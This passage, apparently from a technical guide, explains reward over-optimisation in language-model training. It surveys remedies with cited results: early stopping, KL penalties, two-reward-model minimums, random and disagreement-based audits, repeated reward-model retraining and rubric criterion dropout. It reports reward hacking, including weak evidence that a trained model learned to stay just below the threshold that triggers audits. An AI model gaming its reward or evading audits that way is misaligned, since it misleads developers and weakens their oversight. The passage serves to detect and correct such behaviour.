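The developer should keep the step-200 checkpoint and read outputs from step 600 to find the template. To test a suspected cause, Wang and colleagues remove one feature from the outputs and score them again. In one of their pairings, formatting accounted for 35% of the reward gain that the gold score didn't support.

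If the win rate at equal length had stayed at 58% and only success within 64 tries had fallen, the same reward curve would have meant that the model had become more reliable but less varied, which may be what the developer wants.

### Responses and their costs

Stopping early is the simplest response. In the science run of Yang and colleagues, the best checkpoint scored 67.5% with the stronger judge, while the average over steps 400 to 600 was 50.4%. The developer has to pay for the stronger judge throughout the run. It cost 20 times as much as the training judge here, so it scored outputs only at intervals. Stopping also gives up anything the model might still have learned from a better reward.

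A stronger KL penalty has a similar effect. Gao and colleagues found that it made the gold score level off sooner but did not improve the score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. In single runs by Wang and colleagues, the gold score fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak with a weak penalty and at most 0.007 with stronger ones. But the penalty also holds back real improvement. When Singhal and colleagues tripled it, the outputs won only 43% to 45% of comparisons with those from ordinary PPO.

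Using several judges helps only if they don't share the same weakness. Wang and colleagues tried using the lower of two reward models' scores as the reward. They also tried audits, which replaced the reward for some rollouts with the gold model's score and added a penalty for those that the reward model had overrated. The table gives the win rate against the model from before reward training.

| Change to the reward | Win rate |
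|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| Penalty for length | 60.4% |
| Lower of two reward models | 61.4% |
| Random audits of 2% of rollouts, large fines | 67.2% |
| Random audits of 20% of rollouts, small fines | 71.4% |
| Audits where two reward models disagree | 73.1% |

Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones, partly because a few large penalties made the updates noisy. The audits based on disagreement were meant to cover 5% of rollouts, but their coverage grew to 8.2% as the model changed. There was also weak evidence that the model was learning to stay just below the threshold that triggered these audits.

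A developer can also retrain the reward model on fresh outputs. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each:

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain from k rounds over a single round is βd log k, so going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two. This assumes α and β stay the same in every round. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found that a reward model trained only on an expert's scores had to be updated often, because the language model over-optimised each new version within 200 steps. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written comments was more robust to over-optimisation.

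Changing the score can remove a specific fault, but crude corrections often do harm, as the length penalty in the table shows. Weng and colleagues avoid this by computing advantages from quality alone, then giving a bonus only to shorter outputs whose advantage is already positive, so a bad output gains nothing from being short. Compared with ordinary training, their method made outputs about 30% shorter and achieved 98% to 102% of the average quality gain. The fall on IFBench still occurred, so it must have had another cause.

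Yang and colleagues instead leave out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping half the criteria raised the scores the stronger judge gave late in training by 2 points on medicine and 7 on science, with no extra calls to the judge. The best checkpoints improved much less, and quality still fell after its peak.

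*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias, such as length bias, can redirect training towards another. A developer who changes the score therefore has to repeat all the measurements, including those that showed no problem before.
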